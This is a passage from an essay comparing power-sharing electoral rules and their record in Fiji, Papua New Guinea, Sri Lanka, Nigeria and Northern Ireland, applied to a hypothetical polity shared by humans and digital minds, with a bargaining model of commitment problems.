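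### Requiring support from both camps

A *distribution rule* requires a winner to have support in several places as well as in the overall count. To become president of Nigeria in 1979, a candidate needed the most votes nationally and at least 25% of the vote in two-thirds of the states. Many of Nigeria's ethnic groups are concentrated in particular regions, so support across the states implied support across ethnic groups. Horowitz notes that Indonesia adopted a rule with a similar aim in 2002.

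If a lottery had spread digital citizens evenly across the model polity's constituencies, winning support in many constituencies would not show that a candidate had support from both groups. Human hard-liners would have about 40% of the vote in a typical constituency, so they could pass a 25% test almost everywhere without a single digital vote. The rule would have to count human and digital votes separately, which would again require a register. Under one such rule, each citizen would cast one vote, and a president would need the most votes overall and at least 25% of the vote from each group.

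At the start, nobody would qualify. Human hard-liners have 56% of the human vote, human moderates have 44%, and neither has any digital votes. Either group could meet the 25% test with a million digital votes. The hard-liners already lead, so they would need no more than that, while the moderates would need about 1.3 million to overtake them. So even the hard-liners would have a reason to make digital citizens an offer. This rule is harder on voters than the alternative vote, however, because digital citizens have to make a human their only choice instead of their second or third.

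The main advantage of requiring a quarter of each group's votes is that a group can keep its leverage as its share of the population shrinks. In the later state, the digital moderates would need 2.5 million of the 10 million human votes, even if there were a billion digital citizens, because copying digital minds doesn't add human votes. The danger is that a group might refuse to support anyone. More than three-quarters of its voters would have to refuse, so human hard-liners, with 56% of the human vote, could not cause this alone. They could if the threshold were 50%.

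The constitution therefore has to specify what happens when nobody qualifies, and that fallback can undo the rule. If the candidate with the most votes took office anyway, human hard-liners would win at first without offering digital citizens anything. Repeating the election would keep the old president in office, who might then have good reason to want the next attempt to fail. The delay would also be much harder on fast-running minds.

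Indonesia falls back on a run-off between the top two tickets, in which the winner needs no particular spread of support. At the start, this would suit the model polity well, because two human candidates would compete for digital votes. In the later state, the run-off would be between two digital candidates, so the digital moderates could ignore the 25% rule in the first round and wait for the run-off, where they already led by 14 points.

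The fallback could instead compare each candidate's vote share in the camp where they did worse, and elect the candidate with the highest. Someone with 40% of the human vote and 15% of the digital vote would beat someone with 55% and 5%. This would produce a winner without another election, and even a candidate certain to miss the threshold would have a reason to seek votes from the other camp. But if nearly everyone voted for their own side, a candidate with 3% from each camp could become president and have to govern with very little public support.

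## What happened where vote pooling was tried

Fiji was the first country to adopt the alternative vote for its national parliament specifically to reduce ethnic conflict. It held elections under the system in 1999, 2001 and 2006, and soldiers or gunmen overthrew the winners of the first and third. Papua New Guinea and Sri Lanka have used versions of the alternative vote under different conditions, and Nigeria has used the distribution rule.

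### Fiji's constitution of 1997

In the 1990s indigenous Fijians were about 52% of Fiji's population and Indo-Fijians about 44%. Most Indo-Fijians descend from labourers whom the British brought from India to work in the sugar fields. Sitiveni Rabuka, an indigenous army officer, led a coup in 1987 against a government that most Indo-Fijians supported, and the constitution of 1990 reserved the office of prime minister for indigenous Fijians. But after Rabuka became prime minister, he and Jai Ram Reddy, who led the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party (NFP), backed a commission to rewrite the constitution.

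Lijphart and Horowitz both gave evidence to the commission. Fraenkel and Grofman (2006) write in *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?* that the commission's case for the alternative vote closely followed Horowitz, who called its report "impeccably correct". The commission wanted 45 open seats, in which everyone in a district would vote together, but parliament cut these to 25 out of 71. The other 46 were communal seats, in which members of one ethnic group elected one of their own. Parliament also added a Lijphart-style rule entitling any party with a tenth of the seats to a place in the cabinet.

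Voters could rank the candidates themselves, in which case they had to rank at least three-quarters of them. Or they could tick one party and accept the full ranking its officials had lodged before the election. About 92% of voters ticked a party in 1999. The commission had designed this option to help parties keep their bargains with each other. According to Wadan Narsey, an NFP politician, the parties wanted it because they did not trust their supporters to rank anyone from the other ethnic group.

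### Three elections and two coups

| Party | 1999 | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (mainly Indo-Fijian) | 32%, 37 seats | 35%, 28 seats | 39%, 31 seats |
| NFP (moderate Indo-Fijian) | 15%, no seats | 10%, no seats | 6%, no seats |
| SVT (Rabuka's party, moderate Fijian) | 20%, 8 seats | 6%, no seats | – |
| SDL (hard-line Fijian) | – | 26%, 32 seats | 45%, 36 seats |
| Conservative Alliance (hard-line Fijian) | – | 10%, 6 seats | – |
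| Others and independents | 33%, 26 seats | 13%, 5 seats | 10%, 4 seats |

The percentages are approximate shares of first preferences across all seats, and the seats for 2001 include one that changed hands after a recount.

In 1999 Rabuka and Reddy campaigned together as the moderates who had made the new constitution. Their two parties won slightly more first preferences than Labour, but eight seats to Labour's 37. Labour won only 1.9% of first preferences in the communal seats for indigenous Fijians, but it had agreed to exchange preferences with two moderate Fijian parties, the Fijian Association Party and the Party of National Unity.

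The count in Nadroga, an open constituency, shows how those agreements could change a result. Rabuka's candidate led with 6,377 votes to Labour's 6,239. The Fijian Association candidate was then eliminated with 1,667 votes, and 1,651 of them went to Labour, which won by almost 1,500.

Labour's majority depended on even odder transfers. The VLV, a Christian Fijian party that opposed the new constitution, considered Rabuka a traitor and ranked his party last on key lists, just below Labour. In Lami, where only a fifth of the voters were Indo-Fijian, Labour won at the ninth count on the VLV's seventh preferences. It won another mostly indigenous constituency in much the same way. Without these two seats Labour would have had 35, one short of a majority.

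Labour's leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became Fiji's first Indo-Fijian prime minister and appointed a mainly indigenous cabinet. Some of his Fijian allies rebelled within days because they wanted an indigenous prime minister. On 19 May 2000, a year after he took office, gunmen led by the businessman George Speight seized parliament and held Chaudhry and other members hostage for 56 days. The army eventually arrested Speight but did not restore Chaudhry's government.

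The next election, in 2001, brought hard-line Fijian parties to power, and Speight won a communal seat from prison. The moderates had formed an alliance to promote the kind of compromise the voting system was supposed to encourage, but they lost badly. Many of their lists put Labour last and the SDL just above it, so their votes helped elect the SDL. NFP votes decided the SDL's three closest victories.

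By 2006, two parties held nearly all the seats. The SDL won all 23 indigenous communal seats and Labour all 19 Indo-Fijian ones, and they split the open seats 13 to 12. The SDL's leader, Laisenia Qarase, then gave Labour a substantial share of the ministries, as the power-sharing rule required. After 2001 he had avoided this, despite losing in court, by offering Labour token posts, which it finally refused. The joint cabinet lasted only months. In December the army's commander, Frank Bainimarama, accused Qarase of corruption and of protecting the plotters of the 2000 coup, and overthrew him. Both the army and the government it overthrew had indigenous leaders, so this coup is poor evidence about vote pooling.

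### Why the moderates lost

Fraenkel and Grofman count where the transferred votes went in the open seats, and they classify Labour as the radical Indo-Fijian party.

| Transfers | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to radical | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| Radical to moderate | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Moderate to moderate | 7.2% | 20.2% |
| Radical to radical | 28.0% | 27.5% |

About 70% of vote transfers crossed ethnic lines in 1999 and 47% did in 2001, so Fijian politicians did pool votes, but mostly to defeat a common enemy. Labour and its allies made no agreement on the most divisive questions, such as leases on indigenous land. Across both elections, transfers from one ethnic group elected a moderate from the other in only two open seats, and a recount later reversed one of those results.

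How much the 1999 figures damage the case for vote pooling depends on whether Labour counts as moderate or radical. It had attacked the Rabuka–Reddy accord as a sell-out, but Chaudhry had signed the final constitutional proposal, and the party campaigned mostly on jobs and prices. If Labour was a left-wing party with some ethnic grievances, many of the "moderate to radical" transfers look like a reasonable alliance across the ethnic divide. Horowitz took roughly this view soon after the election and credited the voting system with producing a multi-ethnic government. But that reading does not explain why the two parties that had risked most for compromise won only eight seats between them.

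Before anyone voted, Horowitz also thought Fiji's design had too few open seats and that those seats were not mixed enough. Ben Reilly, an Australian political scientist who otherwise defends the alternative vote, has made a similar criticism. Fraenkel and Grofman reply that only two of the 25 open constituencies had an ethnic minority below 15%, while Horowitz's own Sri Lankan example relied on a minority of 10 to 12%. They see little sign that the communal seats prevented deals in the open ones, given how many votes crossed between groups.

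They seem to be right about the mixture of voters, but the communal seats may have mattered more than they allow. A party that wanted to win some of the 42 seats reserved for the two main groups had to appeal to voters of only one group in each seat, and its leaders could not easily be hard-line there and conciliatory elsewhere.

The tick-a-party option makes the results harder to interpret. Horowitz expects party leaders to bargain over preferences, so their control of the rankings is compatible with his theory. But he also expects voters to punish leaders who use those preferences badly, and a voter who ticked a box may not have known that their vote could end up with Labour. The 70% figure is therefore strong evidence about party officials but very weak evidence of how willing ordinary Fijians were to rank candidates from the other group. Most of the forms needed to separate the ticked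 ballots from the ranked ones went missing at the elections office.

By 2006 Horowitz accepted that the 2001 election had not favoured moderates, and he wrote that there were "no good predictors" of when the alternative vote would favour them. Fraenkel and Grofman saw this as a retreat from his 2003 statements, such as "the alternative vote favors moderates". The same complaint appears in the abstract of their shorter rejoinder, *The Failure of the Alternative Vote as a Tool for Ethnic Moderation*.

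Fraenkel and Grofman think proportional representation would have served Fiji better. The moderate parties won 23 seats in 1999 with 48.7% of first preferences, and three in 2001 with 21.3%. Under proportional representation they would have won about 35 and 15, assuming people had voted the same way. Still, Labour could hardly have governed alone on a third of the vote, and its leader, Chaudhry, would have needed partners with strong support among indigenous Fijians.

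That might not have prevented the coup. David Arms, a Catholic priest who has run many church elections by preferential voting, thought it naive either to blame the alternative vote for all of Fiji's later divisions or to say it played no part. The plotters objected to an Indo-Fijian prime minister, and they might have done so however he had won his majority.

Fiji's military government later replaced the communal seats and the alternative vote with proportional representation. Since 2014 the whole country has been a single constituency with a 5% threshold. Bainimarama's party won outright majorities in 2014 and 2018. After the election of December 2022, Rabuka became prime minister again in a coalition that included the NFP, which had won five seats with about 9% of the vote, though it had won none with 15% in 1999. The coalition depended on a third party, whose board chose Rabuka by a single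 vote, so the new system did not guarantee this outcome either.

### Clans in Papua New Guinea

Reilly's best evidence for vote pooling comes from Papua New Guinea, where people speak more than 800 languages and often vote for a candidate from their own clan. The country used the alternative vote in 1964, 1968 and 1972, under Australian administration. It adopted plurality voting in 1975, the year it became independent, and returned to a preferential system for the 2007 general election.

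*Democracy in Divided Societies* (Reilly, 2001) describes how candidates behaved in the first period. A typical constituency contained many clans, none close to a majority. A candidate who was sure of his own clan would visit others, praise their candidates and ask to be their second choice. Allied clans sometimes agreed to give each other's candidates their second preferences. Under plurality voting, a candidate gained little by visiting another clan's territory, and the visit could be dangerous. He did better to keep his own clan united and split rival clans, for example by paying extra candidates to stand. By the 1990s many members of parliament had won with less than a fifth of the vote.

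Reilly linked the later rise in election violence to the change in voting system. Fraenkel and Grofman doubt it. They attribute the return of tribal fighting in the highlands to the end of colonial policing, and the scattered vote to the number of clans and the weakness of national parties. A seat in parliament was also worth less during the three early elections. Members later gained control of large development funds, which gave clans much more to fight over.

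The return to preferential voting partly tests the two explanations. Under the limited preferential vote, each voter must rank exactly three candidates. The 2007 election was calmer than the one in 2002, and some observers reported friendlier campaigning, but there were also more police and soldiers. The improvement did not last. Researchers from the Australian National University counted about 200 deaths connected with the 2017 election, and dozens of people died in the 2022 election. Because a typical seat has 25 or more candidates, all three of a voter's choices are often eliminated before the final count, so many winners still lack majority support.

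The early campaigns are probably real examples of vote pooling, but they involved dozens of small groups that could combine in many ways, so a candidate whom one clan refused to support could ask another. In the model polity, a human candidate who failed to win over digital voters would have no third group to ask.

### Second choices in Sri Lanka

Since 1982 Sri Lankans have elected their president by ranking up to three candidates. For more than forty years officials never had to count second or third choices, because a candidate always won a majority of first preferences.

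Horowitz argued that boycotts by the Tamil minority had prevented a proper test. Fraenkel and Grofman reply that Tamils who stay at home show how little they want to choose between two Sinhalese leaders. That is unfair to Tamil voters in 2005, when the separatist Tamil Tigers enforced a boycott in the areas they controlled. Mahinda Rajapaksa, the more hard-line of the two main candidates, won that election by about 180,000 votes. In 2015, with the war over, Tamils and Muslims turned out in large numbers for Maithripala Sirisena, who defeated Rajapaksa with 51% of the vote.

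Sirisena, a politician from the majority, won because minorities preferred him, which is the kind of result Horowitz would hope for. But he won on first preferences alone. Lijphart has argued that plurality elections and the alternative vote give politicians "exactly the same incentives to compromise", because under plurality smaller parties can withdraw in favour of a larger ally. In 2015 most of the opposition agreed on one candidate before polling day, which supports Lijphart's argument.

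Officials finally counted further preferences on 22 September 2024.

| Candidate | First preferences | Added from eliminated candidates | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anura Kumara Dissanayake | 5,634,915 | 105,264 | 5,740,179 |
| Sajith Premadasa | 4,363,035 | 167,867 | 4,530,902 |

About 3.3 million people had voted for other candidates, but only 273,131 of their ballots, or 8%, passed to one of the two leaders. Premadasa, who had led in the north and east, where most Tamils live, gained more of these votes than his rival, but this closed only about 5% of the gap between them. Sri Lankan law does not require voters to rank anyone beyond their first choice, and most did not.

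If digital voters ranked human candidates this rarely, only about 2.4 of their 29 points would reach the final count. The human moderate is nine points behind and would lose even after receiving all 2.4.

Ethnicity does not seem to have decided the election. The economy had collapsed in 2022, and Dissanayake campaigned against the politicians he held responsible. Two months later his alliance won a large majority in parliament under proportional representation, and came first in Jaffna, the centre of Tamil politics. The crisis had hurt everybody, and this drew votes across the ethnic divide without help from lower preferences.

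### A quarter of the vote in Nigeria

Nigeria's distribution rule nearly failed to produce a winner when it was first used, in 1979. There were 19 states, and Shehu Shagari won at least a quarter of the vote in 12 of them. Two-thirds of 19 is 12⅔, so lawyers argued about whether he needed a thirteenth. The Supreme Court ruled that he had met the requirement because in Kano he had a quarter of the votes in two-thirds of the state. Every later election has also produced a winner who passed the test without a run-off.

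Nigeria now has 36 states, and a presidential candidate needs at least 25% of the vote in 24 of them. Bola Tinubu won the February 2023 election with 37% of the vote and reached 25% in more states than he needed. His opponents argued that he also needed 25% in the federal capital, Abuja, where he had about 19%, but the courts rejected that argument.

The rule has helped prevent purely regional candidates from becoming president. A northern politician cannot win without southern votes, and parties usually choose presidential and vice-presidential candidates from different parts of the country. But the rule allows the winner to do badly in up to 12 states. Tinubu won in 2023 with only about 6% of the vote in the five south-eastern states, where most people are Igbo.

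A broad spread of votes does not always satisfy the losers. Goodluck Jonathan, a southern Christian, easily met Nigeria's requirement for geographically spread support in 2011, but riots in the north after the result killed more than 800 people.

Nigeria has three large ethnic groups and hundreds of smaller ones, so a candidate can be unpopular with one large group and still meet the threshold. In a polity with only two groups, a two-thirds rule would require support from both. The model polity's version, which requires a quarter of each camp's votes, would therefore be stricter than any threshold a Nigerian president has had to meet. Nigeria's experience is little evidence of whether candidates could meet it in a polity with only two groups.

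### Transfers in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland uses the single transferable vote, a proportional system related to Horowitz's design but without its requirement that candidates win a majority. Since 2017 each constituency has elected five members, so just over a sixth of the votes is enough for a seat, and one community can often supply that alone. Northern Ireland's elections therefore provide evidence about whether voters will cross a divide when they have the chance, but they do not test Horowitz's incentives.

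Paul Mitchell's *The single transferable vote and ethnic conflict* (2014) measured terminal transfers, the votes that leave a party when it has no candidates left in the count. Before the 1998 agreement, almost none crossed between unionists and nationalists. Between 1998 and 2007, an average of 32% of terminal transfers from the moderate UUP went to the SDLP, its nationalist counterpart, and an average of 13% of those from the SDLP went to the UUP.

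These figures are compatible with the earlier finding that most transferred votes stayed within each bloc, because they measure something different. Mitchell's measure excludes transfers between candidates of the same party, which make up most transfers. His averages are also for two moderate parties, whose voters are the most likely to transfer votes across blocs.

The parties in the middle benefit too. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for proportional representation, describes a survey by political scientists of more than 4,000 people after the 2016 election in *2016 Northern Ireland Assembly Election* (2017). It reports that 21% of voters gave some preference to a cross-community party. In 2022 the Alliance Party won 13.5% of first preferences but 19% of the seats, partly because it could collect transfers from both sides. Traditional Unionist Voice, the most hard-line unionist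 party, won 7.6% of first preferences and a single seat. But the system also helped one of the large hard-line parties, the Democratic Unionists, who received many of Traditional Unionist Voice's transfers and won 28% of the seats with 21% of first preferences.

Politicians still take a risk when they recommend a party from the other side. In 2017 the UUP's leader, Mike Nesbitt, said that he would give his second preference to the SDLP. Colleagues publicly disagreed, the party won only ten seats, and he resigned. However, its share of first preferences had hardly changed and the Assembly had just shrunk by 18 members, so voters may have minded less than his colleagues did.

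Transfers across the divide were negligible until a consociational agreement was in place, and increased afterwards under the same voting system. This timing is awkward for centripetalists, because if pooling produced moderation, transfers should have helped to bring about the settlement. Peace and shared government may have made it easier for voters to rank a candidate from the other community.

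### The closest match

Coakley and Fraenkel, in *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting*, compared seven divided polities that had used preferential voting. They found little support for the claim that it encourages moderate parties. They thought that combining few seats per district, compulsory ranking and party-controlled tickets might favour moderates, but might instead help the larger parties or produce erratic results. In Fiji, the combination helped the larger parties and produced erratic results. Most of the cases above also lacked some of the conditions for pooling.

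| Case | Several competing parties | Mixed electorates | Outside votes needed to win | Lower preferences crossed the divide | Moderates survived the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiji, 1999–2006 | Until 2006 | In 25 of 71 seats | In many open seats | Yes, mostly through party lists | Seldom |
| Papua New Guinea, 1964–72 | Many candidates, weak parties | Yes, by clan | Often | Yes, between friendly clans | No clear moderate camp |
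| Sri Lanka, 2024 | Yes | Yes, nationally | Yes | Few voters ranked anyone | Ethnicity was not the main issue |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Yes | Nationally, but not in every state | Yes, across 24 states | No preferences to count | No eliminations |
| Northern Ireland since 1998 | Yes | In some constituencies | For some seats only | Sometimes | Partly |

*Resolving Conflict in Bipolar Societies* (Coakley and Fraenkel 2014) compares Fiji and Northern Ireland because they are the two cases with two large blocs. Fiji is the closer match for the model polity, because it used the alternative vote and its groups had few members in common. It is a discouraging precedent, because moderates there won close to half of the first preferences in 1999, about the same share as in the model polity, and still lost.

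Fiji also makes an alliance between opposing hard-liners look more plausible in the model polity. The VLV helped to install an Indo-Fijian prime minister because it wanted to punish Rabuka. Digital hard-liners could likewise help elect someone who wants to let data centres delete them, absurd as that may seem. With party tickets, they could do this by submitting one form.

Banning party tickets would prevent party officials from making deals over voters' preferences without the voters noticing. It would also remove the device that produced most of Fiji's vote transfers between groups, and might leave the model polity with as few usable preferences as Sri Lanka had. Digital citizens might be better than humans at ranking everyone on a long list, which would help with incomplete ballots but would not reduce distrust between groups.

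The Indo-Fijian population also shrank during these years, as many left the country after the coups. By 2007 Indo-Fijians were about 37% of the population, and politicians had less and less reason to seek their votes. In the model polity, copying digital minds could likewise shrink the human share of the population and give politicians less reason to seek human votes, even if no humans left.

Chaudhry's overthrow illustrates a different danger, that the losing side may reverse an election by force. Indigenous Fijians held most posts in the army, and many of them regarded his election as a loss of control over their country. If a digital candidate won the presidency on human voters' preferences, or digital voters' preferences decided which human won, the losers might react the same way. The alternative vote could put such a president in office, but it would give neither camp a way to stop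 the other from using soldiers or a power switch to undo the result.

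## What makes a power-sharing bargain last

Fiji's coups point to a problem for both models, since neither a veto nor lower-preference votes protect a group from people willing to ignore the constitution. A handful of countries are too few to establish which arrangements tend to survive, so political scientists have also compared many countries.

### Which rules help democracies survive

In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) studied the world's democracies between 1975 and 2015, during which 37 of them broke down. They sorted 19 formal rules into three types. *Inclusive* rules give several groups a share of central government, *dispersive* rules give power to regions, and *constraining* rules limit what any government can do. For each democracy in each year, they estimated the chance that it would still be a democracy five years later, allowing for differences in income,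 growth, ethnic diversity and several other factors.

| Type | Examples | Effect in all democracies | Effect within ten years of a civil war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Compulsory grand coalitions, mutual vetoes, reserved seats | None that they could detect | Survival 8.3% more likely |
| Dispersive | Regional taxes, schools, police and elections | None that they could detect | Survival 19.7% less likely |
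| Constraining | Judicial review, secure terms for judges, religious freedom | Survival rises from 95.1% to 97.5% | Survival 20.9% more likely |

The third column describes an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries typically differ. The last column compares a country near the bottom of each scale with one near the top.

Constraining rules halved the risk of breakdown, and they helped in all ten kinds of difficult setting the researchers tested, including poor countries and new democracies. Inclusive rules, which cover most of Lijphart's guarantees, helped mainly after wars. In one check, they were associated with a higher risk of breakdown in countries with no current or recent civil war. They seemed to prevent elected leaders from seizing total power, but gave no protection against a takeover by the army.

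The results after civil wars are based on only 31 periods of democracy. Only two of those with above-average inclusion broke down, in Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999, so one or two more failures could have changed the results. The data also cover whole states, so Northern Ireland is not a separate case. The 19 rules do not include the alternative vote, so the study does not test Horowitz's main proposal.

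The model polity has not had a civil war, so these results may not carry over to it. If they do, its founders should care more about independent courts and control of the army than about reserved ministries. They could not adopt all the constraining rules, however, because one is a ban on ethnic parties, and the equivalent ban would outlaw all four of the polity's parties.

### Rules and practice

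A constitution can require a grand coalition that never meets. In *Power-sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues therefore combined the same data on formal rules with a record of which ethnic groups actually held office. They then used mediation analysis to separate the part of a rule's effect that works through politicians' behaviour from the rest.

Inclusive rules brought more groups into government, which made groups left outside less likely to rebel but groups inside more likely to fight each other. Going from no inclusive rules to a full set lowers the yearly probability of a rebellion by excluded groups by an estimated 0.017 percentage points and raises that of a war between groups in government by 0.023. These changes are tiny partly because both kinds of war are rare, with 35 of the first and 15 of the second in the data. The two effects roughly cancel out, which may explain why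 earlier studies disagreed about whether power-sharing works.

The rules had no clear effect except through practice. Bormann and colleagues also cite a count of peace agreements in which the parties carried out about 75% of political pacts, 55% of territorial ones and 34.5% of military ones. Military pacts settle who controls the weapons, and their equivalent in the model polity would be a promise about who controls the power supply.

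The model polity has only two segments, so a grand coalition would leave neither outside the government. The remaining danger would be a fight between the partners, so the finding on infighting is more relevant here than the finding on rebellion.

The electoral system may also matter. *Power-Sharing in Post-Conflict Societies* links lasting peace to closed-list proportional representation, where people vote for a party but cannot choose among its candidates. The suggested reason is that disciplined parties provide better public services, which leaves people with less to fight about. This finding would favour the model polity's current electoral system over the single-member constituencies that Horowitz recommends.

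### The selection problem

Comparing countries with and without power-sharing can mislead, because countries do not adopt it at random. Suppose that high-risk countries have a 40% chance of war, which power-sharing would cut to 20%, and that calm countries have a 5% chance and never adopt it. War would then be four times as common under power-sharing, which would make it look harmful even though it had halved the risk in the countries that adopted it.

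The opposite bias can also occur, making power-sharing look more effective than it is. Leaders who already get along may find it easy to agree on a grand coalition, which then gets credit for a peace that would have held without it. Van Schendelen raised doubts of this kind about the Netherlands.

Graham and colleagues tried to reduce both biases by measuring the rules five years before the outcome, so that reforms made in a panic just before a collapse would not count as its cause. They also used *instruments*, which are factors that influence a country's choice of rules but should not affect its stability in any other way. One instrument was how far the country's former colonial ruler shared power at home.

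Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig (2022) took a similar approach to power-sharing in practice in *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?*. Colonial empires' different strategies of rule influenced which ethnic groups held office at independence, and groups that were in government for this reason were less likely to become involved in ethnic civil wars. The book also finds that governments tend to bring likely rebels into office, so a simple comparison of included and excluded groups understates the benefit of inclusion. It concludes that regional self-rule can also help if the same groups have a place in central government.

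Colonial rule is an imperfect instrumental variable because empires also drew borders and chose which groups to recruit as soldiers, and both could affect later wars directly. Researchers also disagree about what keeps the peace. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found that only constraining institutions reduced the risk of civil war, while Cederman and colleagues credit inclusion. Their findings differ partly because the first study measured formal rules and the second measured who held office. A reasonable reading is that reserved posts help when politicians honour them, but courts and civil rights help more reliably.

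Gent, who reviewed the 2022 book, describes its two explanations of how inclusion works. Inclusion removes grievances, and it gives groups confidence that others will keep their word. Confidence would be harder to create in the model polity, because the balance of power there could change so quickly.

### Lijphart's favourable conditions

In *Power-Sharing in South Africa* (1985), Lijphart listed nine conditions that make power-sharing easier. It helps if no group has a majority, the groups are of similar size, and there are not too many of them. It also helps if the country is small and faces a common outside threat, and if the groups live in separate areas, are about equally rich, share some wider loyalty and have a tradition of compromise. He later singled out two as the most important: no solid majority that prefers majority rule, and no large economic inequalities between the groups.

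Size matters because a group with 70% of the vote can govern alone, while one with 40% needs a partner. Cyprus is the standard cautionary example. Its 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, about 18% of the population, 30% of the seats in parliament and a vice-president with a veto. Many Greek Cypriots, who were nearly 80%, saw this as an imposition. In November 1963 their president proposed 13 amendments that would have removed many of the guarantees, and fighting broke out the next month.

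Power-sharing has survived in Belgium and Switzerland despite their Dutch-speaking and German-speaking majorities, respectively. Lebanon had a civil war despite its small population and lack of a majority sect. Lijphart accepted that the conditions he listed as favorable to power-sharing were neither necessary nor sufficient. Critics such as Matthijs Bogaards have complained that the list also changed from one publication to the next. That makes the theory hard to disprove, because a supporter can always point to some condition that a failed case lacked. The list is still useful for identifying where trouble might come from, but not for predicting whether a bargain will last.

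The model polity lacks several conditions that help power-sharing last. Humans start with 71% of the vote, and digital citizens end with 80%. If the digital population doubled every year, the period in which neither side had more than 55% would last only about seven months. Because there are only two segments, every seat one side gains is one the other loses, and the two have never governed together.

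Economic equality also looks unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people might go on producing digital minds until a new one earned only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. Competition could then push wages below what a human needs to live on. Humans who owned land or data centres might become very rich while other humans needed public support, and most digital citizens would work for almost nothing. In that case, humans and digital minds would also disagree about taxes.

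### Why a majority would agree

Horowitz calls the first obstacle to power-sharing the adoption problem. Majorities generally want majority rule and minorities want guarantees, so power-sharing needs the consent of the group that stands to lose from it. In a 2014 essay, he argued that majorities accept strong minority guarantees mainly when they are temporarily weak or when outsiders press them. They may regret the deal once they recover, as Greek Cypriot leaders did. His own proposals face the same difficulty. In Fiji, for example, parliament cut the number of open seats that a commission had recommended.

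A majority that expects to become a minority has a good reason to agree to share power. Among humans, this shift usually happens so slowly that politicians can leave the problem to their successors. Northern Ireland's Protestants were about two-thirds of the population in the 1920s and were still the larger group in 1998. But in the model polity, digital citizens could outnumber humans within two years, before a four-year parliament had finished its term.

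South Africa's white leaders faced a similar change. In a March 1992 referendum, about 69% of white voters supported continuing negotiations that were bound to end white rule. The interim constitution of 1993 gave every party with at least 5% of the seats a right to join the cabinet, but only for five years. The African National Congress, which expected a large majority, would not accept a permanent share of power for its opponents, and the final constitution of 1996 left out the right to cabinet seats. The National Party, which had run the country under apartheid, left the government that year. The final constitution did keep strong property rights and judicial review, and according to research that Graham and colleagues cite, these helped reassure business and the white minority.

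South Africa's outgoing white rulers obtained guaranteed ministries for a short time and limits on government for much longer. Humans in the model polity might be offered the same bargain. It worked tolerably well in South Africa partly because white South Africans still had capital and skills that the new government needed. Humans might have less to offer a digital majority that could do most jobs faster.

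### The commitment problem

Suppose the human majority offers digital citizens a guarantee against deletion now, in return for a promise to respect human vetoes after digital citizens become the majority. Both sides would benefit, but humans have to act first, and by the time digital citizens have to keep their promise, they may be strong enough to refuse. Even if their current leaders are sincere, a more hardline party could replace them. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and James Fearon and Robert Powell have used it to explain why states sometimes go to war even though both would gain from a settlement.

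An example with invented figures shows how an expected shift in power can lead to violence. Humans and digital minds have ten years of national income to divide, worth one unit a year. Either camp can start a showdown, an attempt to take full control by force, which destroys 20% of the remaining income. Humans would have an 80% chance of winning a showdown today because they control the power stations. After a year of digital growth, their chance would fall to 30%.

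1. If humans start a showdown now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 units.
2. If they wait, the digital camp could start one a year later and expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 9 = 5.04 units, so it would accept no less than that from the remaining nine.
3. Even if humans received the whole of the first year's income, waiting could therefore bring them at most 1 + 9 − 5.04 = 4.96 units.
4. Humans do better by attacking now, although the attack destroys two units that the camps could have shared.

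If both sides kept it, an agreement to give humans 70% of each year's income would leave both better off than a showdown today. Humans would get 7 units instead of an expected 6.4, and digital citizens would get 3 instead of an expected 1.6. But a year later, digital citizens could expect 5.04 units from breaking the agreement, compared with the 2.7 they would still receive by keeping it. Humans can foresee this, so the promise doesn't reassure them.

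In general, humans prefer an immediate showdown if

*p*(1 − *c*)*T* > *T* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)(*T* − 1)

where *T* is the number of years, *c* is the share that a showdown destroys, and *p* and *q* are the humans' chances of winning now and a year later.

The formula suggests two remedies. The first is slower growth. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, rather than 30%, they could gain as much by waiting as by fighting. A limit on new digital minds might therefore prevent a war as well as protect the balance of votes. The second is to make a later fight more destructive for whoever starts it. If it destroyed about 43% of all income, perhaps because digital citizens still depended on chip factories that only humans could run, the digital camp would have less reason to break its word.

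Digital technology could also make matters worse. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, but that an attacker who hacked or replaced a digital population could leave the hardware intact and keep its output. In the example, humans would therefore lose less by attacking digital citizens and have more reason to strike early. Digital citizens who understood this might hide or strike first.

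Great wealth could help a power-sharing bargain last. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a future in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01% might still be more than 90% as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as one in which humans receive everything, because there would be so much to share. A very rich digital majority could then keep its promises to humans while giving up very little of its wealth. But humans would depend on its goodwill, since they couldn't punish it for breaking those promises. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that agreements that give each party weight according to its bargaining power come close to "might makes right" and offer little to the vulnerable.

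The speed of digital minds could also make a bargain fail sooner. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and revolutions kept happening at their usual intervals, but on a digital timescale, a human would live through an implausible number of them. In the data from Graham and colleagues, an average democracy had a 95.1% chance of lasting five years. If digital politics ran a thousand times as fast, five subjective years would pass in less than two calendar days, and a calendar year would contain 200 such periods. At the same risk per period, the chance of surviving that year would be 0.951²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Even with the better figure of 97.5%, it would be only about 0.6%. Politics in the model polity would probably not speed up this much, because human voters and power stations would slow it down. Still, a constitution only as stable as the average human one might collapse while its first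 human ministers were in office.

### Outside guarantors

If two groups can't trust each other's promises, a third party may be able to enforce them. Barbara Walter, who studied how civil wars end, argued that fighters rarely disarm unless outsiders guarantee their safety. Northern Ireland, Lebanon and Bosnia each had a very different kind of outside help.

| Place | Main guarantors | Main powers | Main weakness |
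|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | The British and Irish governments | A treaty, legislation in London, independent monitors | Unionists and nationalists each distrusted one of them |
| Lebanon | Syria | An army of occupation | It used its position for its own ends |
| Bosnia | NATO, later the European Union, and an international High Representative | Troops, imposed laws, dismissal of officials | Local politicians could leave hard decisions to foreigners |

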